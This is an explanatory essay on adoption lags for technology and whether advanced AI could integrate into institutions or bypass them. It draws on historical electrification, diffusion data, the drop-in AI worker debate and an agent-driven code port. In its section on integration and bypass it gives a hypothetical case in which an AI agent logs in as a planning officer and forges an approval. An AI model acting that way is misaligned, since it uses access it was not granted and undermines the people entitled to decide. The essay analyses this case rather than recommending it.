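# Whether advanced AI can integrate itself into existing institutions or bypass them

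## Why institutions adopt technology slowly, and how AI might change that

Hospitals, factories, courts and ministries usually take years, and often decades, to put a new technology to ordinary use. A technology's adoption lag is the time between its becoming available and its coming into ordinary use in a given place or sector. The lags for railways, electric motors, tractors and personal computers differed greatly in length. Much of an adoption lag is spent on human work, as people learn the new tool, write software for it, redraw procedures and argue with regulators. An advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system able to do that work might shorten its own lag. A superintelligence, meaning a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, might not need hospitals and ministries to adopt it at all. The question is whether either of these things would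 happen, or whether even very capable AI would face the same kind of delay as earlier technologies.

The speed at which institutions adopt AI matters for safety as well as for economic growth. Hospitals, power grids, laboratories and weapons arsenals run serious hazards with their current staff, equipment and procedures. If adoption lags persist, those hazards will continue for years after someone has built an AI that could reduce them. A hospital whose prescribing errors kill patients, for example, will keep making those errors until it changes how it prescribes, however capable AI becomes. If the lags collapse, the old hazards may fall sooner, but regulators, staff and the public will lose the time they would have had to find faults in the new system.

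### Invention, diffusion and bypass

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguish four things that people often confuse. Invention is developing new AI methods, such as large language models (the systems behind chatbots). Innovation is developing products and applications from those methods. Adoption is when one person, team or firm decides to use a technology, and diffusion is the broader social process through which adoption rises. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, applies these terms to lawyers: the next version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion is large numbers of law firms taking up the tool. One firm's decision to buy it would be adoption.

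Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades, partly because people can have a tool without using it much. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Generative AI had gained users faster than the personal computer, which reached 20% of adults within three years, but it may well have spread more slowly when measured by hours of use. Those numbers are two years old and use has very probably risen since, but the comparison still depends on whether one counts users or hours.

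AI can also come into ordinary use in three different ways, which a town planning office can illustrate. In integration, AI works inside an existing organisation, under its rules and with its data, equipment and staff. For example, software checks each application for missing drawings, and a planning officer then reads it and signs. In an authorised bypass, AI or its developers go around an established procedure because a government has waived it or opened another route. The council might decide that a garden shed needs no officer's signature if approved software has checked the plans. In an unauthorised bypass, AI or its developers go around the procedure without permission from anyone entitled to give it. For example, a builder's AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) might log in as the officer and mark the plans approved. The same model could be used in all three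 cases, but they differ in legitimacy, which is the acceptance, by law and by the people affected, that a decision-maker has the right to decide.

### The slow electrification of the factory

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) makes the best-known historical argument for long lags in adopting technology. Economists were puzzled that rapid innovation in microelectronics had brought so little measured growth in productivity, and David pointed them to the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and motors were probably driving factory machinery a year later. Yet in 1899, on David's figures, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half.

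The reasons lie in how steam factories worked, which Devine (1983) reconstructed in *From Shafts to Wires*, largely from what engineers wrote at the time. A single engine turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. The shafts and belts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a room or the entire plant. Because one engine drove every machine, owners built factories with many floors around it, according to History News Network's retelling of David's argument.

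Factories that first adopted electric motors used them to replace the steam engine and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they had displaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts of the old kind. This saved little. By 1891 engineers had compared the costs and found that electricity was usually cheaper for plants that needed a small amount of power, while steam was still cheaper for plants that needed a lot. Owners who held back therefore had practical reasons. Their existing system worked and they knew its faults, and electric motors used in the old way offered no great gain.

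The gain came when owners rebuilt the factory around the motor. They first put machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft ("group drive"), and later gave each machine its own motor ("unit drive"). Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, because a shaft no longer fixed their positions. Narayanan and Kapoor, drawing on David, add that production lines required different hiring, training and process control, which firms could develop only by experiment. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, connect the productivity surge after the First World War to this new kind of factory, which also needed less fixed capital.

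The timing of productivity growth is consistent with electric motors having raised it. By 1929 they made up about 78% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories. In the figures Devine uses, manufacturing output per hour of labour grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. Output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in the next ten years. These figures don't prove that motors caused the gains, because the engineers Devine cites describe new motors and better organisation arriving together, and national totals can't separate their effects from each other or from everything else that changed after the war. Some older plants kept their line shafts until the 1960s.

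Cleverer engineers could probably have avoided some of this delay. While factories were still using electric motors to turn their old shafts, the mechanical engineer H. C. Spaulding argued that manufacturers had failed to see electricity as a way of distributing power inside the plant. Better thinking can fix that kind of failure. But large supplies of direct current were expensive or not on sale in the early years, and a factory laid out around a central engine stayed that way until somebody paid to rebuild it. Neither David's figures nor Devine's shows how much of the forty years was due to slow thinking and how much to slow building.

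### How long countries have taken

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. In an earlier draft (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), the average was 47 years, the median 35 and the standard deviation 39, so the average is a poor guide to how long a particular technology takes to reach a particular country.

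Comin and Hobijn estimate when countries adopted technologies from data on their use, such as ship tonnage, electricity output or the number of computers, because for most technologies nobody recorded the adoption date. In their model, use climbs steeply just after adoption and then flattens, so they can infer the date from the shape of the curve after allowing for national income. For steam and motor ships, whose invention they date to an American patent of 1788, they estimate adoption in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method does not work for every pair of country and technology. Of the 1,278 pairs with enough data, they kept 836, and most of the rest implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented.

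The kind of technology accounted for 54% of the variation in adoption lags, and the country for 18%. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, whereas personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so computers did not start it. Comin and Hobijn note that it cannot continue in a straight line. If it did, starting from the 14-year lag for the personal computer, which they date to 1973, the lag would reach zero for technologies invented in about 2006.

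*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The table lists some of its estimates, with the event from which each lag is measured.

| Technology | Start of the clock | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | American steamboat patent, 1788 | 119 years |
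| Electricity | Edison's power station in New York, 1882 | 49 years |
| Solar power | Silicon cell at Bell Labs, 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | First computer with a microprocessor, 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | Introduction of its basic protocol, 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | 2 years |

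The starting points in the middle column are a reason for caution about concluding from this that digital technology has almost eliminated the lag. The lag for 4G is measured from when a finished product went on sale, while the lag for solar power is measured from a cell in a laboratory, so the 56 years include a great deal of further innovation. The 4G series also counts people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. (The abstract's figure of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000 is hard to reconcile with the paper's estimates of 7 years for 3G and 2 for 4G.) Some physical technologies were also adopted quickly. The estimates are 13 years for heart surgery and 14 for oxygen steelmaking, about the same as for personal computers, though they are based on fewer countries.

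These numbers are also hard to apply to AI because they measure when a country starts to use a technology, which can be long before its use becomes ordinary. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that rich and poor countries had converged in how soon they adopted technologies but diverged in how far the technologies then spread. Fink and colleagues put the intensity of use in developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones. A chatbot reaches any country with an internet connection on the day of its release, so its lag by this measure may be close to zero, even though a hospital in the same country may still be years away from using it in patient care.

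### What fills a lag, and what AI could remove

Comin and Hobijn measure lags without trying to explain them. Fink and colleagues list the usual causes of delay as new skills, supporting infrastructure, reorganisation, finance, technical standards and regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor add the need for safety testing, limits on sharing sensitive data, and the large amount that organisations know but have never written down. For judging AI, the useful way to sort all this is by what would happen if thinking became much faster. Compressible time is the part of a delay that people spend on thinking, writing, coding or negotiating, which faster cognitive work could shorten. Incompressible time is the part that more intelligence does not shorten while the rules and physical processes stay as they are. Most causes of delay contain some of each:

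- Learning is largely compressible for the AI itself. The people who work beside it still have to change their habits.
- Software and data work, such as connecting two record systems, is almost all compressible once the organisation has granted access to its data.
- Reorganisation starts as a design problem, which compresses. Finding out whether the new arrangement works takes trial runs with real staff.
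- Legal approval involves a lot of drafting and reading that AI could speed up. Statutory waiting periods, public hearings and signatures that the law reserves for a human stay as long as the law does.
- Testing in real time is mostly incompressible. In a clinical trial, researchers have to wait and see what happens to the patients.
- Construction has a compressible design stage. After that, crews pour concrete and wait for it to set.
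- Consent is the hardest to place. AI could prepare a negotiation in minutes, but patients, unions and voters make up their minds at their own speed, and elections have dates.

The sorting is a judgement and some entries could move, as a hospital prediction tool from the software company Epic shows. The tool was supposed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it looked accurate in the company's internal validation. In hospitals, Narayanan and Kapoor report, it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It failed because one of its inputs recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly relying on a diagnosis that had already been made. A sharp enough reviewer could have caught this without testing the tool on real wards. Some real-time testing makes up for analysis that nobody did, and that portion is compressible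 after all. The size of the portion will vary, and in a safety-critical sector (a field in which errors can kill or do large irreversible harm, such as medicine, transport or nuclear power) regulators have good reason not to take a developer's word for it.

A little arithmetic shows why the split matters so much. Suppose that a delay consists of $C$ years of compressible time and $N$ years of incompressible time, one after the other, and that AI does the compressible work $k$ times faster. The old delay was $N + C$. The new one is

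$$N + \frac{C}{k}.$$

If six years of a ten-year delay are compressible, an AI that works 100 times faster than people ($k$ = 100) shortens those six years to 0.06 of a year, or about three weeks. The other four years don't change, so the new delay is 4.06 years and adoption is about 2.5 times faster. No value of $k$, however large, brings the delay below four years, a result computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase in speed, which already cuts the delay to 4.6 years.

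If only one of the ten years were incompressible, the same AI would cut the delay to 1.09 years, roughly a ninefold speedup. Two people can therefore agree about how capable AI will become and still disagree about how fast it will change a hospital, because they assume different values of $N$.

The formula adds up the stages as if each had to wait for the one before, but in practice stages overlap. If a firm can write its software while builders put up the plant, six years of cognitive work and four of construction take six years in total. Infinitely fast AI would cut that to four, a gain of only 1.5 times. Where construction takes longer than the software work, speeding up the software saves no time. Overlap can also work in AI's favour. An organisation that can prepare five versions of a plan in advance doesn't have to wait for one decision before it starts work on the next.

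The other limit is that $N$ is not fixed. Part of it is physical, but part of it comes from rules, which people can change. In the ten-year example, a legislature that abolished a one-year waiting period would save more time than raising $k$ from 10 to infinity. $N$ can also grow. If AI makes applications almost effortless to write, but the law still requires a human official to read each one, the official's queue gets longer.

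Integration and bypass therefore act on different parts of the delay. Integration shrinks $C/k$ without changing the rules. An authorised bypass reduces $N$ with the agreement of those who set the rules. An unauthorised bypass also targets $N$, but it can remove only the waiting that the rules impose, so the builder whose agent forged the planning approval still has to build the shed.

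## The argument that AI workers would onboard themselves

Several writers argue that advanced AI would differ from earlier technologies because a capable enough AI could integrate itself into a company, as a new employee does. When factories adopted the electric motor, owners and engineers had to rearrange them to suit it. A new accountant asks where the files are, finds out who approves what, and is useful within a few weeks, without anyone redesigning the company first.

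The argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people define in many ways. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses a demanding definition in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025). He defines AGI as a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remote-controlled robots that can do by itself what ambitious human adults do, such as running companies, doing research and learning new skills. He says no such thing exists yet. A drop-in AI worker is a more modest hypothetical AI that an employer could hire like a remote human employee and that would learn how to do the job by itself.

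### The argument in steps

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known version of the argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). He starts from Byrnes's remark that highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join an economy immediately, and that AGI will be able to do whatever they do. With Patel's additions, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

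1. Skilled immigrants do useful work soon after they arrive, and nobody has to redesign the economy for them.
2. AGI could do whatever those immigrants do, including finding out for itself where it is useful.
3. AGI would also have advantages that no human newcomer has. It could read a company's chat history and shared files in minutes, its copies could share what each had learned, and an employer who had vetted one copy could simply run more of them.
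4. Employers would pay for such workers. They already pay knowledge workers tens of trillions of dollars a year.
5. Therefore AGI would spread through companies more easily than human employees do, and companies hire people all the time.

Patel also argues that because companies have not taken up today's AI models in this way, those models are not AGI. Some people say the models are good enough and economic diffusion just takes time, which he calls "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He thinks the models fail because they can't learn on the job as people do, and he expects it to take another five to ten years for AI to do so at a human level.

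He made the same case to Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei disagreed with much of it.

### What immigrants have besides skill

Byrnes compares AI to a carefully chosen group of immigrants, so the comparison covers only an AI with their qualities. That is reasonable, since he is talking about AGI. But immigrants find work partly because of things other than ability, and an AI would not acquire those by becoming more capable.

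An immigrant on a work visa is a legal person in the new country from the first day and can sign an employment contract, open a bank account and sue her employer. An AI can do none of this in its own name. This matters less inside an existing company, where the AI can work under the company's accounts and contracts. In many legal systems the company is already liable for mistakes its human staff make at work, so liability alone need not keep an AI out of an ordinary office job. Legal personhood matters more for an AGI that founds companies, because it depends on somebody with legal standing to own the shares and answer to creditors.

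Licences are a bigger problem for the analogy. An immigrant surgeon keeps her skills when she moves, but she usually can't operate until a licensing body has accepted her qualifications, and she may have to retrain. Pilots and lawyers face similar hurdles. The experience of skilled immigrants therefore supports the people who expect delay in safety-critical sectors. Exam results would not settle whether AI can do these jobs. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor note that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but argue that this is very weak evidence of its ability to practise law. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the subject, and lawyers spend much of their time on work that is harder to test.

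Immigrants also enter workplaces that already have equipment, such as a hospital ward with beds and monitors for a nurse to use. An AI doing remote desk work is almost as well placed, because its tools are software. But the AI itself runs in data centres, which take a year or two to build, according to Amodei. Adding one copy costs little, but running enough copies to staff an economy would require a great deal of construction. The analogy is also weaker at that scale because each immigrant is a small addition to an economy arranged around people, whereas Patel imagines billions of human-like intelligences on servers. An economy might absorb those quickly too, but its ability to absorb one programmer is weak evidence that it could.

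The claim about immigrants holds for work that needs no licence, in a firm that has a vacancy and the tools for the job. The claim that AGI could do whatever they do is only partly true, because AGI would by definition match their abilities but would lack their legal standing.

### Reading the files and copying the worker

Fast reading is the most solid of the advantages Patel lists, at least where people have written down what a newcomer needs to know. Programming is the best case. Amodei told Patel that engineers using Claude to write software rarely complain that it hasn't worked at the company for a year, because it can read the existing code instead. Patel replied that software is unusual because the code is a written memory of the job, and he did not know how many other jobs have one. That reply also limits his claim about reading a company's files in minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue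 that because so much organisational knowledge is unwritten, AI developers will have to repeat the process of trial and correction in each sector, and perhaps in each organisation for complex tasks.

Patel's video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. Amodei expects a future AI to learn them by going through Patel's old interviews, the history of edits and the reactions on social media, and by asking his staff questions. Most of the learning would then take an afternoon. The rest would take longer because it depends on how viewers react to new episodes. If the show comes out weekly, for example, an AI that tries a new style of editing gets reactions to it only once a week.

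Sharing lessons between copies works well within one company, but confidentiality limits it between companies. A law firm will not want information from a year of its cases to reach a copy working for a rival, and in health care the law may forbid such transfers. An AI developer could try to keep the general skills and remove the confidential information, roughly as lawyers do when they change jobs, but it would have to convince clients and regulators that it had succeeded.

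Patel compares hiring to a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and often pay for a dud. Vetting an AI once and copying it would remove much of that risk, though how much depends on how similar the jobs are. Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. At a dinner, an AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so a custom training run for every such task would cost more than it was worth. For the same reason, passing one laboratory's tests would not show that a copy could read another's slides. An AI that learned like a person would adapt, but each laboratory would then want to check how well it had adapted.

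Copying also multiplies faults. A hundred human recruits make different mistakes and catch some of each other's, whereas a hundred copies are likely to make the same one. An untested update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, changed it for every user at once and led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, cites the incident to show how reckless adopters can be, but it also shows how widely a single fault can spread. After such an incident, a safety regulator would want more testing before the first copy goes to work, even if every later copy is free.

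### Why use might jump late and suddenly

Leopold Aschenbrenner described the drop-in worker in 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes earlier. It was smart enough to do a decent part of many people's jobs but knew nothing about the company. To become a drop-in worker, he argued, a model would have to take in the company's documents and conversations, work on one problem for the equivalent of weeks, and use a computer as a person does.

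Aschenbrenner argues that weaker models require a lot of "schlep", the tedious work of changing procedures and building software around them, and that a drop-in worker would require far less. If developers improve the models faster than companies can finish this work, the drop-in worker will arrive while most companies are still integrating earlier models, and AI use will jump. He calls this a "sonic boom" effect.

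A company that foresaw this might do well to wait. Suppose that integrating today's model takes 36 months, and that a drop-in worker available in 24 months will take only 3 months to integrate. A company that waits would finish in month 27, nine months before one that starts now, though the one that starts now would get some benefit along the way. Slow adoption now is therefore compatible with very fast adoption later, so past adoption curves are a poor guide if Aschenbrenner is right about the schlep.

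Aschenbrenner's ingredients for a drop-in worker have partly arrived. Amodei said in February 2026 that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months, though he still considered unreliable computer use an obstacle to deployment. But Anthropic's revenue had also grown about tenfold in each of the two preceding years, with no true drop-in worker on sale. Companies evidently got plenty of value from the intermediate models, at least for programming, so any jump will start from a higher base than Aschenbrenner suggests. He also makes an exception for medicine and law, where society's choices or regulation could easily slow the rollout.

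The writer Gwern expects a sudden change for a different reason, arguing in *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard* that organisations contain few "AI-shaped holes". Until recently people were the only general intelligence anyone could hire, so organisations arranged their work to suit people. A model that can do much of a job but not all of it cannot fill any of the vacancies. Once it can do the whole job, it may replace the worker with little warning.

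Gwern suggests a test for whether missing AI capability is what holds up a task: ask whether you could hand the task to a human who worked for free. If you couldn't, a lack of AI isn't what is stopping you. He applies the test to his own writing, using a short essay on why cats bite people who are petting them. He valued the essay at about $100 and the AI feedback on it at less than 5% of that. The models of the time had learned the relevant facts, but they had no access to his notes and did not write like him. He thought they could probably have produced the essay from a one-sentence idea if he had first reorganised his entire way of working.

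Patel's experience suggests otherwise. He told Amodei that he still pays people to do tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He said models do "a seven-out-of-ten job", and he can't coach them as he would an employee. He already hires people who can do this work, so the models' missing capability is the better explanation for why he hasn't handed it to them. Both accounts are anecdotes about one person's work, and the models have improved since. Still, they make it hard to believe that slow uptake always has the same cause, whether weak models or slow organisations.

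Remote work may already be making some firms easier for AI workers to join. The essay *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* compares remote work to the shipping container, which let machines handle cargo that dockers used to load piece by piece. When staff moved out of the office, firms had to standardise routines they had never spelled out. A firm that can employ someone it never meets has already solved part of the problem of employing a drop-in AI worker. Remote work does little about Gwern's other obstacle, the employee or department that wants the integration to fail because somebody's career depends on the data staying unread, though a human newcomer would face the same resistance.

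### "Fast, but not infinitely fast"

Amodei expects AI to spread much faster than past technologies but still to take time, a pace he calls "fast, but not infinitely fast". His evidence comes from selling Claude Code, an AI agent for programmers that a developer can install alone and start using at once. Individual developers and young start-ups adopt such products many months before, for example, a large company that sells food. At the large company, the legal department has to review the product, it has to pass security and compliance checks, and technicians have to set up accounts and permissions for everyone. Executives have to be convinced that it is worth perhaps $50 million, and then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will start using it.

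A drop-in worker could do much of this paperwork, such as drafting the security assessment and answering the lawyers' questions, in minutes. But somebody at the company would still have to read the answers and take responsibility for them. Patel's comparison with hiring leaves this out because companies already have a system for hiring people. It includes standard contracts, payroll, background checks and a routine for issuing passwords, all supported by employment law. A new employee gets through it in days because people spent decades building it. A company has to build an equivalent system for AI workers first.

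But companies mostly have to do this once, not for every AI worker. Once the legal and security departments have cleared an AI for one kind of job, further copies need no review until the model or the job changes. Each company would therefore probably wait a long time, then add AI workers much faster than it could hire people. Amodei reports that many customers already take shortcuts in their usual purchasing procedure for Claude Code, so the wait is also shorter when people want the product enough.

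Amodei's purchasing plans fit what he says. He guesses that a "country of geniuses in a data center" is one to three years away, and that trillions of dollars in revenue would follow a year or two later, or possibly as many as five. Anthropic has to order computing capacity a year or two ahead. He says it would go bankrupt if it bought enough for $1 trillion of revenue and the growth came a year late, so it buys less. This caution could also reflect doubts about the technology, but Amodei says he is less certain about diffusion.

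Amodei and Patel disagreed less than the word "cope" suggests. Patel granted that diffusion might cause a slight slowdown. Amodei said that he doesn't believe AI has basically reached AGI, and that everyone in Washington would know if the country of geniuses existed. They disagree about the delay after AGI arrives. Patel expects almost none, and Amodei expects one to five years. Both estimates are far shorter than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

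### Whether cautious or aggressive adopters set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes have grave consequences, because of safety concerns. In earlier research, they collected about 50 applications in which organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for instance by predicting crime, insurance risk or child mistreatment. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models are harder to understand, so it is harder to foresee all the conditions in which they might fail, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration enforce caution.

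Their "speed limit" works through a loop in which developers release a system on a small scale, study its errors, improve it and release it more widely. DeepMind's AlphaZero program could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because its errors harmed nobody. Developers of driverless cars have needed more than two decades because safety limited how much they could expand with each release. Greater intelligence would not remove that limit by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to knowledge that requires experiments on people, from drug testing to economic policy, and add that societies probably should not let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

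The AI Futures Project replies that human teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the slowness of AI only shows that current systems need too much data, and developers can reduce that need. This is convincing about how quickly AI could learn to drive, but less convincing about how quickly it would be allowed to. Regulators license a teenager after a short test partly because they know from millions of earlier teenagers how well the test predicts safe driving, and because her errors are limited to one car. A flaw in a driving system is repeated in every car that runs it. The public might therefore want a more data-efficient AI to be tested over just as many miles, even if it needed fewer to learn.

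The group's main objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most conservative adopters, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Doctors have started consulting chatbots on their own, without the hospital approval that older prediction tools needed. The group also cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. The adopters that matter most in its forecasts are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. Laboratories face little regulation and know better than anyone how to use AI. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week, and the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025. The group concedes that industry has higher barriers, especially where adoption requires building robots and refitting factories. It also suggests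 that superintelligent systems could get bureaucracies to cut red tape.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. They repeat that having access to a model doesn't mean using it much, and add that even in high-risk professions most uses of AI are mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. They don't expect more capable models to remove the barriers. In their experience, AI tends to speed up parts of the work that were not the bottleneck, because earlier software had already taken the easy gains, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place. They note that OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the farm-machinery maker John Deere to fit its models to the work, so the models are not onboarding themselves there. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their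 whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

Each side is right about a different kind of adopter. Aggressive adopters determine how quickly others follow when they can gain without anyone else's cooperation and their gain puts pressure on rivals. An AI laboratory can benefit from automating its research even if slower laboratories don't, and they will hurry to follow. The same is true of armies. But if one hospital adopts a safer way of prescribing, patients at other hospitals are no safer until those hospitals adopt it too. In a shared system, the slowest member can also hold back the fastest. An airline that buys better software still depends on air traffic control, which, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century.

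Limits on how fast AI spreads in dangerous fields are also less automatic than Narayanan and Kapoor's examples suggest. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated high-frequency trading probably played a part, as proof that societies can regulate new uses of AI. Regulators introduced new curbs on trading after the crash, but the technology had already spread because it needed no approval. Regulators can limit the speed of adoption only where rules are in place before the technology spreads, as they were in drugs and aviation.

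After these corrections, the argument covers fewer jobs than Byrnes and Patel claim, though still a great many. It is strong for work that companies already give to remote staff, that requires no personal licence, and that depends mostly on recorded knowledge. In a company that has already cleared an AI for such work, drop-in AI workers would probably spread faster than human recruits could. The argument is weakest for jobs such as surgeon or reactor operator, where newcomers are held back mainly by things other than an employer's reluctance.

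### Testing the gap between wages and revenue

To support his backwards version of the argument, Patel wrote in December 2025 that the AI laboratories' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude" too low, or about 10,000 times smaller than it would be if their models could do what knowledge workers do. He put knowledge workers' wages in the tens of trillions of dollars a year. In the interview with Amodei, he put human wages in general at more than $50 trillion.

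The gap was smaller than Patel's four orders of magnitude when he wrote. Amodei put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $10 billion at the start of 2026. OpenAI's was over $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). The $50 trillion figure is about 1,700 times the two companies' combined revenue, a gap of 3.2 orders of magnitude. The gap is close to four orders only if Anthropic is counted alone.

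The latest figures are much higher but less certain. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) relied on one unnamed source for the end-of-July figure, and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) also relied on unnamed sources. Both figures are annualised from a recent period, so they are not what either company actually earned in twelve months. The table compares the revenue with $50 trillion and with $20 trillion, a low reading of "tens of trillions".

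| Revenue counted | Amount | Gap to $50 trillion | Gap to $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, start of 2026 | $10 billion | 5,000 times (3.7 orders) | 2,000 times (3.3 orders) |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, around the end of 2025 | $30 billion | 1,700 times (3.2 orders) | 670 times (2.8 orders) |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $135 billion | 370 times (2.6 orders) | 150 times (2.2 orders) |

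So the gap is now between two and three orders of magnitude, and the doubtful sourcing hardly affects that. If both reported figures were double the true ones, $50 trillion would be about 740 times the two companies' combined total, a gap of 2.9 orders of magnitude. Counting Google and the other developers would narrow the gap a little.

AI revenue appears to have grown faster than either Patel or Amodei expected. Patel expected models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, and on these figures two companies had passed the first hundred billion in 2026. Amodei guessed in February that Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth would slow somewhat that year. Tenfold yearly growth from $10 billion would have brought the company to about $38 billion by the end of July. If Reuters's source is right, it reached $65 billion, so growth sped up.

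Patel is right that today's models still earn far less than a full substitute for knowledge workers would earn at human wages. But revenue depends on price as well as capability. If an AI did $100 worth of office work for $1, it could replace every office worker in the world and its developer would collect only 1% of their former wages. Revenue also can't be used to distinguish Patel's explanation from the one he rejects. During 2026, the labs released stronger models while their customers were working through the legal and security reviews that Amodei describes, and both would raise sales.

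To separate the two, one would have to hold the model fixed and watch whether use keeps growing. ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, offer a rough version of that test. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after these models were released, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 introduced an automatic switch that picks the model for the user. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5 was itself a new release, and many people may have had no question that needed a thinking model. Still, the capability had been available for most of a year, and much of the delay in using it ended when users no longer had to choose it themselves.

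## AI agents inside existing companies

Software companies are about the easiest places for AI agents to integrate themselves, because the work is digital, much of what a newcomer needs to know is in the code, and programmers don't need a licence. If agents can do their own integration work anywhere, they should be able to do it here. In May 2026, agents did most of the integration work in a job that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a small team a year.

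### Half a million lines in eleven days

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how AI agents translated all 535,496 lines of Bun, a software tool he created, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days while he supervised. The agents ran a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Bun runs and packages JavaScript programs, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Zig requires programmers to free memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust blocks many such mistakes before a program can run.

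The work went in this order:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude which Rust pattern should replace each Zig pattern, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory.
2. He tested the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent translated, two checked the result against the original, and a fourth made corrections.
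3. Agents translated the rest, with about 64 running at once at the peak. The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, without the translator's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong.
4. None of the new code worked at this point. Agents fixed the compiler's errors, then got single commands to run, then worked through the failing tests until every test passed on all six platforms.
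5. Sumner made sure that the tests had really run, tried some commands himself, and merged the new code into Bun's main version.

He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and looking for faults in how they worked. When he found one, he corrected the process and left the agents to redo the code. For example, two minutes into the third step, agents sharing a folder began to shelve and discard each other's work, so he had Claude change their instructions to forbid the commands responsible.

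Bun's existing test suite, as well as the model's ability, made this possible. The suite had more than a million checks, and because the tests were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, they worked whatever language Bun itself was written in. The agents could therefore check for themselves whether the new program behaved like the old one, and Sumner could judge a million lines of new code without reading all of them.

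He also had the authority to accept the result. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so the same company owned the tool, the model and Claude Code, which was the first big product to switch to the new version. No purchasing department or outside client had to agree. Users who distrusted the port could stay on the old version, which limited the harm a mistake could do.

Those ties are also a reason to treat the account with care, since Sumner works for the company whose model he is praising. The comparison with three engineers working for a year and the cost of about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices are both his own estimates. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) independently confirmed one important part of the account when he found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code.

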